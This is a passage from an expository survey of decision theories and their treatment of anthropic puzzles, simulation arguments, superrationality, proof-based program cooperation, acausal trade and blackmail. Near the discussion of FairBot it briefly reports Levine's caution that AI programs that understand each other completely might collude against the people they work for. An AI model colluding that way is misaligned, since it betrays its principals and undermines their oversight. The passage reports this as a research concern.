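| Holds the other junction fixed | 0.67 | 0.74 |

A follower of EDT reasons as if both choices change together, while a follower of CDT holds the other choice fixed. A halfer who follows EDT and a thirder who follows CDT both keep to the plan. According to Armstrong, these two kinds of agent generally make the same decisions, so one can't work out an agent's view of probability or its decision theory from its behaviour alone.

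### Copies in green and red rooms

In 2009 Yudkowsky posed a dilemma with twenty copies of one agent. A "logical coin", such as a distant binary digit of pi that the agent has not calculated, determines their rooms. On heads, eighteen copies wake in green rooms and two in red ones; on tails, the numbers are reversed. Yudkowsky asks every copy in a green room whether he should pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each in a red room. He does so only if they all say yes. The copies care about one another's money as much as their own.

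| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in green rooms | 18 × $1 = $18 | 2 × $1 = $2 |
| Copies in red rooms | 2 × −$3 = −$6 | 18 × −$3 = −$54 |
| Total | $12 | −$52 |

Before the experiment, heads and tails are equally likely, so a policy of saying yes is worth

0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20

A copy that wakes in a green room updates to a 90% probability of heads, since eighteen of every twenty green rooms occur on heads. By its calculation, saying yes is worth

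0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60

So every copy in a green room agrees to a deal that the original agent wanted it to refuse. Some copies are in green rooms however the coin lands, so this happens every time. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent that updated on such evidence would rewrite itself to stop updating on it. The conflict doesn't depend on the agent caring about its copies. Suppose it only wants paperclips, and agreeing creates one on heads and destroys three on tails. The policy of agreeing loses one paperclip on average, but a copy in a green room expects to gain 0.6.

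A TDT agent would take the deal because, although it treats its answer as the answer of every copy in a green room, it still updates on the colour of the walls. A UDT agent refuses because it compares the two policies by their expected values before updating, which are −$20 for accepting and $0 for refusing.

Holding the other choices fixed helps less here than it did with the driver. If a copy in a green room expects the others to say yes, its own yes completes the deal, which it values at $5.60, so it says yes. If it expects the others to say no, its answer makes no difference. A causal theorist can therefore approve either answer as long as all the copies give it, and causal reasoning alone doesn't rule out yes, the answer that loses $20.

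Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should count only its share of the responsibility, which is one-eighteenth on heads and one-half on tails. Yes is then worth

0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2

and the copies refuse. Yudkowsky disliked this idea at first, but he was also uneasy about giving up the update. An agent that can't treat its own situation as evidence may be unable to reject the idea that it is a Boltzmann brain, a short-lived brain with false memories that random motion has thrown together. One reply was that a UDT agent doesn't need to reject it. The agent chooses for everything that runs its algorithm, and almost all the good it can do lies with the instances that are not Boltzmann brains.

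A commenter restated the problem without copies. Twenty people each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either eighteen green marbles and two red ones, or the reverse. Everyone who draws a green marble must say yes or no, and the payoffs are the same as before. Yudkowsky agreed that this was the same problem. Someone who draws a green marble is surely right to be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green, so the mistake must lie in how she uses this probability when other people with the same policy are also answering. The dilemma is a good argument for choosing policies as a group, but a weaker one for the claim that copies should not update their beliefs.

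### Decisions without self-locating probabilities

Armstrong proposed leaving out the probabilities that halfers and thirders dispute. His anthropic decision theory uses only facts they agree on, such as the chance of heads, what the agent values, and whether the copies are identical. He adds a few principles about consistent choice. One is that an agent can commit her future self to a decision, unless that self will have forgotten the commitment or will want different things.

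Another principle is that a problem's history makes no difference if the agents, choices, consequences and ordinary probabilities are the same. Suppose Beauty takes an extra drug that makes her forget her life before Monday but leaves her knowledge and preferences intact. If someone then offered to sell her those memories back while she decided, she would have no reason to buy them. She should therefore decide as she would if she had no life before the experiment and the coin had determined whether the experimenters created one copy of her or two.

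In that version, suppose each copy can buy a ticket for x dollars that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. On heads, one copy buys a ticket and loses x. On tails, two copies each gain 1 − x. An agent who cares about the total welfare of her copies values the policy of buying at

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

so she will pay up to about 67 cents. An agent who cares about their average welfare values it at

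½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

so she will pay up to 50 cents. The first agent bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, although they have the same beliefs about the coin.

Selfish copies are harder to analyze. Two copies may both want "everything for me" and yet disagree about who should get the money, because "me" refers to a different person for each. Armstrong distinguishes psychological from physical selfishness and finds that they lead to different decisions. Some philosophers defend thirding with Dutch book arguments, arguing that people with other probabilities will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. Armstrong replies that these arguments rely on hidden assumptions about how much each copy cares about the others.

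The method needs an extension when the agents aren't identical, because they then have to form beliefs about how their decisions are connected. Armstrong uses what he calls "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about these connections that become true when the agents hold them. He describes the result as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT. He claims only that agents who follow it can secure certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory.

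### From probabilities to values

Dai had already made a similar proposal in *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher* (2009). The presumptuous philosopher is a character Bostrom invented to criticise thirders. In his thought experiment, physicists are left with two theories, T1 and T2, which the evidence supports equally, but T2 implies a trillion times as many observers. The philosopher tells them not to bother with the experiment that would decide between the theories, because she thinks her own existence makes T2 about a trillion times more likely.

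In Dai's version, the experiment costs $1. If the physicists skip it and T1 is true, they will build a power plant that relies on T2, and it will explode and kill someone. A UDT agent doesn't treat its own existence as evidence, so it still gives each theory a probability of 1/2. But its algorithm runs a trillion times more often if T2 is true, so a policy of skipping the experiment saves a trillion people $1 each for every person it kills.

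The agent therefore has to decide whether a trillion small savings can outweigh a death. An agent that adds up everyone's welfare may agree with the philosopher, while one that cares about average welfare will pay for the experiment. Dai wrote that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". A commenter pointed out that this connection can also be a problem for thirders, because someone who accepts their rule and maximises utility is committed to running a 50% risk of killing someone to save $1.

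The usual objection is that this leaves the original question unanswered. One commenter on Dai's post thought that UDT corrected some mistakes but moved the real problem into an unspecified "preference". In a later discussion, someone objected that a person who goes through many copying experiments will remember some results more often than others. How often she should expect to see each result seems to be a question of fact, whatever she cares about.

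Dai replied with an example in which an experimenter repeatedly makes two copies of a man and asks all three to guess whether they are the original. The experimenter rewards each correct guess by making another copy of the guesser and giving that copy a cake, then deletes everyone but the original. The survivor remembers having been the original every time, yet "I am a copy" is the better guess because it earns two cakes instead of one. The objector answered that deleting observers to change the frequencies is cheating, and that if we count everyone who ever guessed, a third of them were originals.

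The example shows that the results a survivor remembers can be a poor guide to betting, but not that the man has no reason to expect one thing rather than another when he opens his eyes. Designers may not need to settle what he should expect, because a machine with clear values can choose a policy without an answer. But people also want to know whether the universe is large or whether humanity is likely to die out soon, and a total utilitarian's bets don't answer those questions. Dai was not sure either. He had argued for giving some individuals less weight according to a measure of complexity, but also that the choice of prior probabilities might be more or less arbitrary.

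### You may be the simulation

One of FDT's defenders appealed in the Bomb case to the possibility that you are the predictor's simulation. The same possibility can be used to defend one-boxing without giving up CDT. If Omega predicts your choice by simulating you, you may be the simulation, in which case your choice determines what Omega puts in the opaque box. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested this in 2005, as did the statistician Radford Neal in 2006. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine the limits of this idea in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*.

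If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the real agent to receive $1,000,000 more. If you are real, it costs you $1,000. When the two are equally likely, one-boxing is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This calculation counts only what the act would cause. A TDT agent acts as though it sets both the forecast and its physical choice, but here the agent controls only one of them and doesn't know which. One-boxing is better if the chance of being simulated is above 1 in 1,001.

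The argument depends on three premises:

- Omega makes its forecast by running a simulation of the agent.
- The simulated agent can't tell that it is simulated.
- The simulated agent cares about what happens outside the simulation.

An accurate predictor has some reason to make its simulations hard to recognise. If the simulated agent could tell what it was, it might choose differently from the real one, and the forecast would be wrong. But Omega only needs to predict the choice correctly, and a simplified model might do that without having any experiences. You could then be sure that you were not the model. Small differences can also defeat the argument. Cooper and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins who wear shoes of different colours. Each twin can see which one she is, so neither can suppose that she is making the other's choice, and under CDT both should defect.

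An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the real world wants Omega to fill the box, whether or not the agent is simulated. A purely selfish agent may not care what happens outside the simulation, because its simulated self will never spend the money. One defender of the argument replied that "what is best for me" should mean what is best for anyone with my identity. A critic answered that he would not want to be thrown into the sun, even if someone then simulated him perfectly. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with an even chance of being simulated will take one box if it values a dollar for the real agent at more than a tenth of a cent. So little concern is enough because the prize is a thousand times larger than the amount it gives up by taking one box, and an agent would need much more concern in other problems.

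The probability of being simulated needs care too. Suppose Omega is right only 75% of the time, because it tosses a coin and simulates you on tails but fills the box at random on heads. This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, since you face the boxes once on heads and twice on tails. A halfer gives a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder gives 1/3. With the usual sums, both take one box. But suppose the opaque box can hold only $2,500. A policy of one-boxing is then worth $1,875 and a policy of two-boxing $1,625. A thirder who follows CDT still takes one box:

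1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 = $167

A halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes, because by her calculation one-boxing earns $125 less. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that when all connections are through exact copies of the agent, a thirder who follows CDT can always endorse the best plan.

Even a thirder has to avoid counting the same prize twice. In one variant of the counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $101 on heads, and on tails it pays $100 if it predicts that you would have paid. A policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. Suppose Omega runs two simulations on tails, so that someone who hears the request has a 2/3 chance of being simulated. If she credits herself with the whole $100 whenever she is simulated, paying appears to gain $33. But if Omega follows one of the two simulations at random, each controls only half the prize, and paying loses 33 cents:

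2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101 ≈ −$0.33

The simulation also has to be the one that Omega consults. Another commenter imagined a friend, Bill, who creates a perfect simulation of you but has no influence on Omega. You might well be Bill's simulation, but that would give a follower of CDT no reason to pay, since nothing Bill's simulation does would cause Omega to give anyone money.

### Predictors that do not simulate

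As in the Bomb case, the predictor might study your brain instead of simulating you, or it might rely on a test of your genes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that you should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway. If only a thing's behavior determines whether it could be you, a forecast that always matches your choice might count. This is plausible if the forecast retraces your deliberation step by step, but much less so if it comes from a genetic test, because you would then have to give some probability to being a laboratory result.

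They also ask when one can at least treat a predictor as if it ran simulations. In their example, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice, with her memory erased in between. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, then each time Theodora cooperates with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

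Dorothea can imagine that Theodora runs three simulations of her at each awakening, then with probability 5/6 does what the majority did and otherwise does the opposite. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated. CDT then allows three policies, which are to cooperate with probability 0, about 0.36, or about 0.88. The last is the best plan and the middle one is the worst. So the simulation argument can justify the best plan, but it doesn't always lead the agent to choose it.

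An exact model of this kind exists only when F can be written as a polynomial with non-negative coefficients in the probabilities of the agent's actions. Other smooth relationships need either a series of increasingly close approximations or a rule that assigns the self-locating probabilities directly, without simulations. Cooper and colleagues provide such a rule and prove that it always makes the best plan acceptable to CDT. The probabilities it assigns don't depend on the payoffs, which is some defence against the charge that they simply built the desired answer into the rule. But they say openly that they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, and a causal theorist can reply that justifying a good policy is no reason to hold a belief.

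Their methods don't work when the prediction changes abruptly with the agent's policy, as it does under Nozick's rule that the opaque box stays empty if the agent decides by coin toss. For some problems with such jumps, they prove that no reasonable set of self-locating beliefs can make the best plan acceptable under CDT. By "reasonable" they mean that an agent must give some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

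## Cooperation between agents that have no contact

A copy of you will choose as you do, and a stranger who reasons as you do may too. If you both know this, you may be able to cooperate without exchanging a message. Writers on LessWrong applied this idea to AI programs and to civilisations that will never be in contact.

### Hofstadter's twenty letters

In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter sent the same letter to twenty people he knew and asked each to answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting the others. He then matched each answer against the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each from their match and two defectors earned $1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing.

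Hofstadter (1985) hoped that most people would cooperate. He argued that if reasoning alone settles the answer, all rational players must reach the same one. Each player therefore only has to compare getting $57 if everyone cooperates with getting $19 if everyone defects. He gave the example of a schoolgirl and a schoolboy in distant counties who both divide 507 by 13. If she first gets 49 and then corrects it to 39, she also changes her mind about what he has written, without changing anything on his paper. For the same reason, he thought you should cooperate even if the other players' sealed answers are already on your desk.

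Hofstadter called players superrational if they are rational, count on one another to be rational, and take this into account in their reasoning. His correspondents were not superrational. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while six cooperated and earned $15 each. At least two of the six had other reasons for cooperating, such as not wanting a magazine to name them as defectors. One defector, Scott Buresh, assumed that he was typical and noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time. He inferred that about a third of the others would cooperate, and calculated that he would then earn about three times as much by defecting. He treated his inclinations, but not his final choice, as evidence about the other players. His forecast was nearly right, but Hofstadter thought he had stopped reasoning too soon.

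Thinking alike can also make a group do worse. In a game that Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented, each of twenty people may push a button to get $100 for certain. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back has an expected payoff of about $826 if each of the other nineteen holds back with a probability of 99%, but only about $88 if that probability is 88%. A player who feels a slight doubt may infer that everyone feels it, which is a reason for greater doubt, and so on until they all push. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that clever people might be more prone to it than slow ones.

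He also ran a lottery for his magazine's readers, with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Readers could claim as many entries as they liked on one postcard. He estimated that about 10,000 people had thought about it seriously. If each had rolled a 6,667-sided die and sent a single entry only if a particular face came up, the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 people wrote in, and fourteen of them claimed a googolplex of entries, a number with too many digits to write out, which reduced the prize to practically nothing. He had just explained the argument for restraint to these readers, though people who write in to win a lottery are hardly typical.

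### How closely two players must match

The later debate mostly used a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Defect | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

As with imperfect twins, an agent that follows EDT cooperates only if the other player is likely enough to make the same choice. If the agent expects a match with probability r, whichever choice it makes, cooperating is worth 5r and defecting is worth 6 − 5r, so it cooperates only if r is above 0.6.

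The words "whichever choice that is" are important. Two people who each defect nine times in ten, quite independently, will make the same choice 82% of the time, but neither one's choice is evidence of the other's. It is safer to use two probabilities. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates if you do, and q the probability that it cooperates if you defect. Cooperating is worth 5p and defecting 1 + 5q, so EDT recommends cooperating only if

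p − q > 0.2

Learning about the other player can weaken the reason to cooperate. In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai described a player with enough computing power to simulate its opponent completely. Once it knows the opponent's move, it can't learn anything more about that move from its own choice, so it defects. The opponent foresees this and defects too. Both would do better if the stronger player were less able to predict the weaker one, and Dai added the case to his list of unsolved problems.

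He also asked how anyone could measure the correlation between two agents that weren't identical or easily proved equivalent, when nobody could even say what probability to give a mathematical conjecture. Yudkowsky answered that people seem to use this kind of uncertainty successfully all the time, but admitted he had no formal theory of it.

### Submitting a program to play against TDT

Dai's August 2009 counterexample to TDT uses the same payoffs. In it, a designer does better by submitting a CDT program, which earns 6, than a TDT program, which earns 5. Omega's TDT programs have read her program's code but can't tell whether they are playing against it or each other.

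The TDT programs lose because they cooperate with everyone or with no one. Let s be the chance that a TDT program is facing another of its kind. Cooperating is worth 5s, and defecting is worth 1 because the others of its kind will defect too. A TDT program therefore cooperates whenever s is above 0.2, even if there are almost four defectors for every TDT program. In Dai's game s is 0.5, so the TDT programs cooperate.

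One commenter imagined the same thing happening in nature. Alice is a TDT agent born into a large population of TDT agents. Bob is born into a similar population, but a mutation makes him follow CDT. Both play many prisoner's dilemmas against neighbours who can't tell which theory they follow. If a fraction s of the neighbours follow TDT and the rest defect, Alice earns 5s per game and Bob earns 1 + 5s. If higher earnings lead to more children, people like Bob will multiply until TDT agents are no more than a fifth of the population, and then everyone will defect.

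Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed reflective consistency only for problems where the payoff depends on what an agent decides and not on any other feature of its algorithm. The claim holds with this restriction, but the restriction excludes most games between agents who reason about one another.

Yudkowsky's other reply compared Dai's program to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. The cardboard may sometimes win without being more rational than the players it beats. He was wary of relying too heavily on this argument, because a card that reads "take only box B" beats a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem. He thought the deciding factor was who wrote the card. Dai's designer picks a defector because she foresees that the TDT programs will cooperate anyway, so her choice depends on theirs. Yudkowsky granted that members of a small group could get away with defecting if they somehow settled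 their choice first and the majority couldn't recognise them. His theory did not determine who settles first, and he called this gap "the real key issue".

Dai was not convinced, and asked whether it was better to be reflectively consistent or to win. He had raised a related problem under *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Two people each design an AI, and the AIs will play a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. If the designers would defect against each other in person, it seems they should also build AIs that defect, even if this means adding an exception to a decision theory they otherwise accept.

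Yudkowsky's restriction does not exclude every difficult case. *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes problems in which the reward depends only on which boxes the agent takes, yet TDT appears to do worse than CDT. For example, Omega might simulate a standard TDT agent, whoever is playing, and fill the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. A TDT player then has to take only the opaque box, since the simulation will do the same, and gets $1,000,000, while a CDT player takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Whether this is fair depends on whether Omega may use one particular algorithm to set everyone's prize.

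### Programs that read each other's code

Defectors could exploit Omega's programs because they couldn't identify their opponents. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that avoids this by reading its opponent's source code. It cooperates if the code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz treated the choice of a program as a move in a larger game. If both players submit the Howard and McAfee program, neither can gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs with this property a program equilibrium.

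Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named the program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Its weakness is that it compares text instead of behaviour. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that a CliqueBot defects against a program that behaves identically but is formatted differently. A designer could instead write a program that simulates its opponent and copies its move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

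Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Vladimir Slepnev, who also devised the proof-searching agent for Newcomb's problem, had already shown this in an unpublished draft. Let A be the statement that one FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the other does.

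1. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Peano arithmetic can therefore establish from their code that if A is provable, B is true, and that if B is provable, A is true.
2. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By the first step, A and B are then both true.
4. Peano arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so it proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
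5. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".
6. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself.

This theorem also led an agent to take $5 instead of $10, but here it leads both programs to cooperate. The outcome depends on which act requires a proof. If each program instead defected when it found a proof that the other defects, and cooperated otherwise, the same argument would show that both defect.

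Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different formal systems. The next table gives the payoffs to the program in each row, using the figures from Dai's game. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against its own copy | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
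| CooperateBot | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| DefectBot | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| PrudentBot | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

An opponent exploits a program by defecting while the program cooperates. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, since FairBot never cooperates without a proof that its opponent will. PrudentBot is safe for the same reason. CliqueBot is safe because it cooperates only with its own copies. Any defector can exploit CooperateBot.

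PrudentBot improves on FairBot by running a second check. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 6. For the second proof, PrudentBot assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because no proof of DefectBot's cooperation exists, and Peano arithmetic can't rule out such a proof without that assumption.

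Barasz and colleagues argue against treating it as a virtue that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates unconditionally. They give the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital but doesn't, so one could describe it as cooperating, yet nobody would conclude that she owes it to the virus to infect her friends. Much of the world is like CooperateBot in this sense, because it doesn't respond to predictions of what we will do.

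A program can behave exactly like FairBot against every opponent that decides by proof and still be exploitable. For example, JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. An opponent that cooperates only with programs whose code exactly matches FairBot's will therefore exploit JustBot.

There is also no program that is best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes a program for any feature of its code. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they could not turn that expectation into a satisfactory definition of the best program.

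FairBot can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) limits the search to proofs of length at most k. Two such programs defect if k is too small for any proof, but Critch proved that they cooperate once k is large enough. This is surprising because one might expect each program to search up to the limit, find nothing and defect, whatever the value of k. Levine still lists the size of the necessary k as an open problem, and without an answer nobody can say how much computation this cooperation would take.

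According to Levine, Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised some of these results on proof-based cooperation in Lean 4, a system that checks mathematical proofs by machine, and automated the writing of such proofs for pairs of programs. Another line of work returns to programs that simulate their opponents. These programs run the opponent's code and respond to what it does, but occasionally act without simulating, so that two of them don't simulate each other forever. Their supporters consider them more robust than programs that search for proofs.

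The person who submits the program does not need an acausal decision theory for any of this. Her choice of code causes the opponent's response, because the opponent will read the code, so a follower of CDT has good reason to submit PrudentBot. She should not submit a program that applies CDT during the game, because it would treat the opponent's move as independent of its own and defect. Like the argument from self-modification, this shows only what kind of program to build.

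Barasz and colleagues considered whether their results mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". Their programs exchange code with perfect reliability, and the computations may be intractably long. In games with more than one good outcome, programs modelled on FairBot would still have to bargain over which to choose. Levine adds that cooperation between AI programs isn't always desirable, since programs that understand each other completely might collude against the people they work for.

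### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is an exchange of benefits between agents who never interact. Each helps the other because it predicts that the other will do the same, or because their choices are correlated. For example, suppose one agent wants as many paperclips as possible, another wants staples, and they live in regions that will never be in contact. Each can make either ten of the item it wants, or nine of that item and five of the item the other wants. If both choose the second option, each gets fourteen of the item it wants instead of ten.

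| | Other helps | Other does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 14, 14 | 9, 15 |
| Do not help | 15, 9 | 10, 10 |

These are the payoffs of Dai's game with nine added to each. An agent that treats its choice as evidence will therefore help if doing so raises the probability of the other's help by more than 0.2. The trade depends on three premises:

- Each agent can model the other well enough to know what it wants and how it would respond.
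- Their choices are linked, so that if one of them did not help, the other would be less likely to.
- Each cares about what happens where the other is. The paperclip maker must value paperclips that it will never see.

The need to model the other agent can conflict with the need for a link between your choice and its choice. As Dai's stronger player shows, if you know for certain what the other agent will do, your choice is no longer evidence about it. You need to learn its policy, meaning what it would do if you helped and if you didn't. FairBot can learn this from its opponent's code, but an agent whose partner is in another region has no code to read. It has to infer from general knowledge that such a partner probably exists and reasons in a suitable way. If agents can make offers like this, they may also be able to make threats.

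In August 2009, a commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* suggested the idea of trading with other possible worlds, and pointed out that such trade can use only information both sides share. Suppose you send a perfect simulation of your mind away on a spaceship. As long as neither of you learns anything new, you will think alike and can act together. If you then read a newspaper, you can no longer predict the simulation's actions from decisions based on what you read. To keep acting together, you have to choose as if you hadn't read it, much as an agent using UDT chooses without updating.

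CDT gives an agent no reason to cooperate with a partner in another region, because nothing in one region affects the other. This remains true if the agent can rewrite itself, since it would make itself cooperate only with predictors that will examine its new code, and a distant agent will never examine it. The exception is an agent that thinks it may be a simulation in its partner's region, since its choice would then have effects there.

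### Cooperation across a large universe

In 2009, Yudkowsky considered the possibility that AI designers in distant parts of reality might already form a correlated group if they were thinking about the same problem in the same way. He said he would not act on most of this reasoning in real life, given how little he understood it. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld used a related idea to argue that people should change what they do now. Later writers call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds.

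Oesterheld begins with a simplified version of Hofstadter's experiment. Twenty people who think alike each choose whether to give the other nineteen $2 apiece or to take $5 for themselves. Each gets $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone takes. He thinks they should give, because giving makes it more likely that the others give too.

He then supposes that the universe is vast, or that there are many universes, so that many agents somewhere think about such choices as we do. Imagine that you care only about reducing suffering, and that little suffering remains where you live. You can achieve either 1 more unit of what you want or 100 units of what distant agents want, for instance by creating a happy society that makes art and does science. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art lives in a world full of interesting things and neglected misery. She could relieve the misery while giving up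 little of what she wants. If she reasons as you do, your decision to help her is evidence that she helps you. When each of you can provide 100 units to the other by giving up 1, you should help if doing so raises the probability that she helps you by more than one percentage point.

Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should pursue the same compromise, a sum of their different values weighted so that each agent gains equally. He argues that an agent should help even those who can do nothing for it, because doing so is evidence that others help it when it can do nothing for them. In practice, he recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and ensuring that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory.

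An obvious objection is that human choices are too weakly correlated. Hofstadter's friends split fourteen to six after reading the same letter, and he himself described such decisions as the result of many pressures that differ in strength from person to person. Oesterheld's reply depends partly on numbers. In his giving game with n other players, EDT recommends giving if

p − q > 5/(2n)

The gap must exceed about 0.13 for nineteen others, but only 0.0000025 for a million. The comparison with a large universe is reasonable if one good deed benefits everyone who shares the relevant value, as a happy society might.

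Oesterheld also points out that we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices provide, and he therefore thinks superrationality has few implications for dealings on Earth. A simple model shows how quickly your own choice loses weight as evidence when you can observe other people. Suppose you start out thinking every possible proportion of cooperators is equally likely. If you cooperate, your estimate of the proportion rises to two-thirds, and if you defect, it falls to one-third. Once you have seen the choices of n people like you, the gap between the two estimates is only 1/(n + 3), which is less than five percentage points after nineteen people. In the giving game with nineteen others, seeing five people's choices is enough to make EDT recommend taking the money. Nobody has seen what agents in distant parts of the universe do, so our own choices may be better evidence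 about them than about our neighbours.

This reply relies on EDT, or something close to it. The model treats your choice as a sample from a population, as in the smoking lesion problem. A TDT or FDT agent would first take its own inclinations into account, then count only those agents whose decisions depend on the same computation as its own. Some distant agents may reason through the same argument to the same conclusion, but showing that they share a computation with a human is much harder than showing that they resemble one statistically. A CDT agent would give no weight to either the shared computation or the resemblance.

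The other agents' values are also unknown. Oesterheld thinks that evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution can provide at least weak evidence about them. He accepts that we can't benefit agents who care nothing for our part of the universe. Mistakes about values make the exchange less attractive. If distant agents correctly identify what you want only one time in ten, their help is worth 10 units on average instead of 100, so cooperating is worthwhile only if your choice raises the chance of their help by more than ten percentage points instead of one. The agents also have to arrive at the same compromise without discussing it. Oesterheld calls his conclusion an extraordinary claim and says that it needs much more research.

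Later work has defined correlation more precisely but has not shown how strong it is between agents that have no contact. The embedded equilibria defined in 2025 assume that the relation between the players' policies is known. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program could use logical induction to estimate whether that program will cooperate, and revise the estimate as it finds more proofs. This is a step towards the formal theory that Dai found missing in 2009. But a logical inductor can only assign probabilities to precise statements, such as "this program cooperates", and nobody has the program of an agent in another part of the universe.

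## Blackmail, threats and who commits first

An agent that acts on its predictions of other agents is open to threats as well as offers. Supporters of the acausal theories claim that their agents resist extortion, while agents that follow CDT or EDT invite it. The claim is true when a blackmailer picks her victims by predicting who will pay. It is much less clear when she can commit in advance, or can reason about how the victim reasons about her.

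### A threat that is worth making only to people who pay

Yudkowsky and Soares took their main example from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and once the program is running she can't stop it herself. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she expects him to pay.

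Her caution makes sense. If p is the chance that he pays, starting the program is worth

1,000p − 1,000,000(1 − p)

to her, which is positive only if p is above about 0.999.

A victim who follows CDT gets the threat and sees that the program is already running. He would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing, so he pays. A follower of EDT makes the same comparison and also pays. The blackmailer can work this out beforehand, so she can safely threaten either one. Before she made her prediction, both would gladly have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

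An FDT agent compares the two outputs its decision function could give on receiving a threat.

| Victim's response to a threat | What an accurate blackmailer does | Victim's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Starts the program | $1,000 |
| Refuse | Leaves him alone | $0 |

Refusing is better, so the agent would refuse, and the blackmailer never starts the program. As in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent reasons that if it responded differently, it would probably have seen something different too.

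FDT agents refuse to pay blackmailers, but they will pay in other situations. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver rescues only people he expects to pay, so an agent disposed to pay gets out of the desert. With a blackmailer who threatens only people she expects to pay, the same disposition gets the agent threatened.

Now suppose she sometimes makes mistakes. Let e be the chance that she threatens someone who will in fact refuse, and suppose she always threatens people who will pay. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is the better policy while e is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%, which gives refusers an expected loss of $900. At 0.11% the loss would be $1,100 and an FDT agent would pay. (They print this second rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip, since the expected loss would then be only $110.)

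With an error rate of 0.09%, nine refusers in ten thousand still receive the threat. Each knows that the blackmailer has misjudged him and that paying would now save him $999,000, but he refuses anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares call such conclusions odd but accept them. They argue that he wouldn't even want to switch to CDT just this once, because he supposes that an algorithm willing to switch would attract more blackmail. The example doesn't settle the dispute over such conclusions. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs rules out this refusal just as it rules out taking the bomb, and by the standard Schwarz uses to defend taking both transparent boxes, the unlucky man should pay.

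### A letter that brings only news

EDT agents are also vulnerable to a letter that contains no threat. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call the case XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "one or the other but not both". You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how you would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. She sends it only if exactly one of these is true:

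- You have no termites, and you will pay.
- You have termites, and you will not pay.

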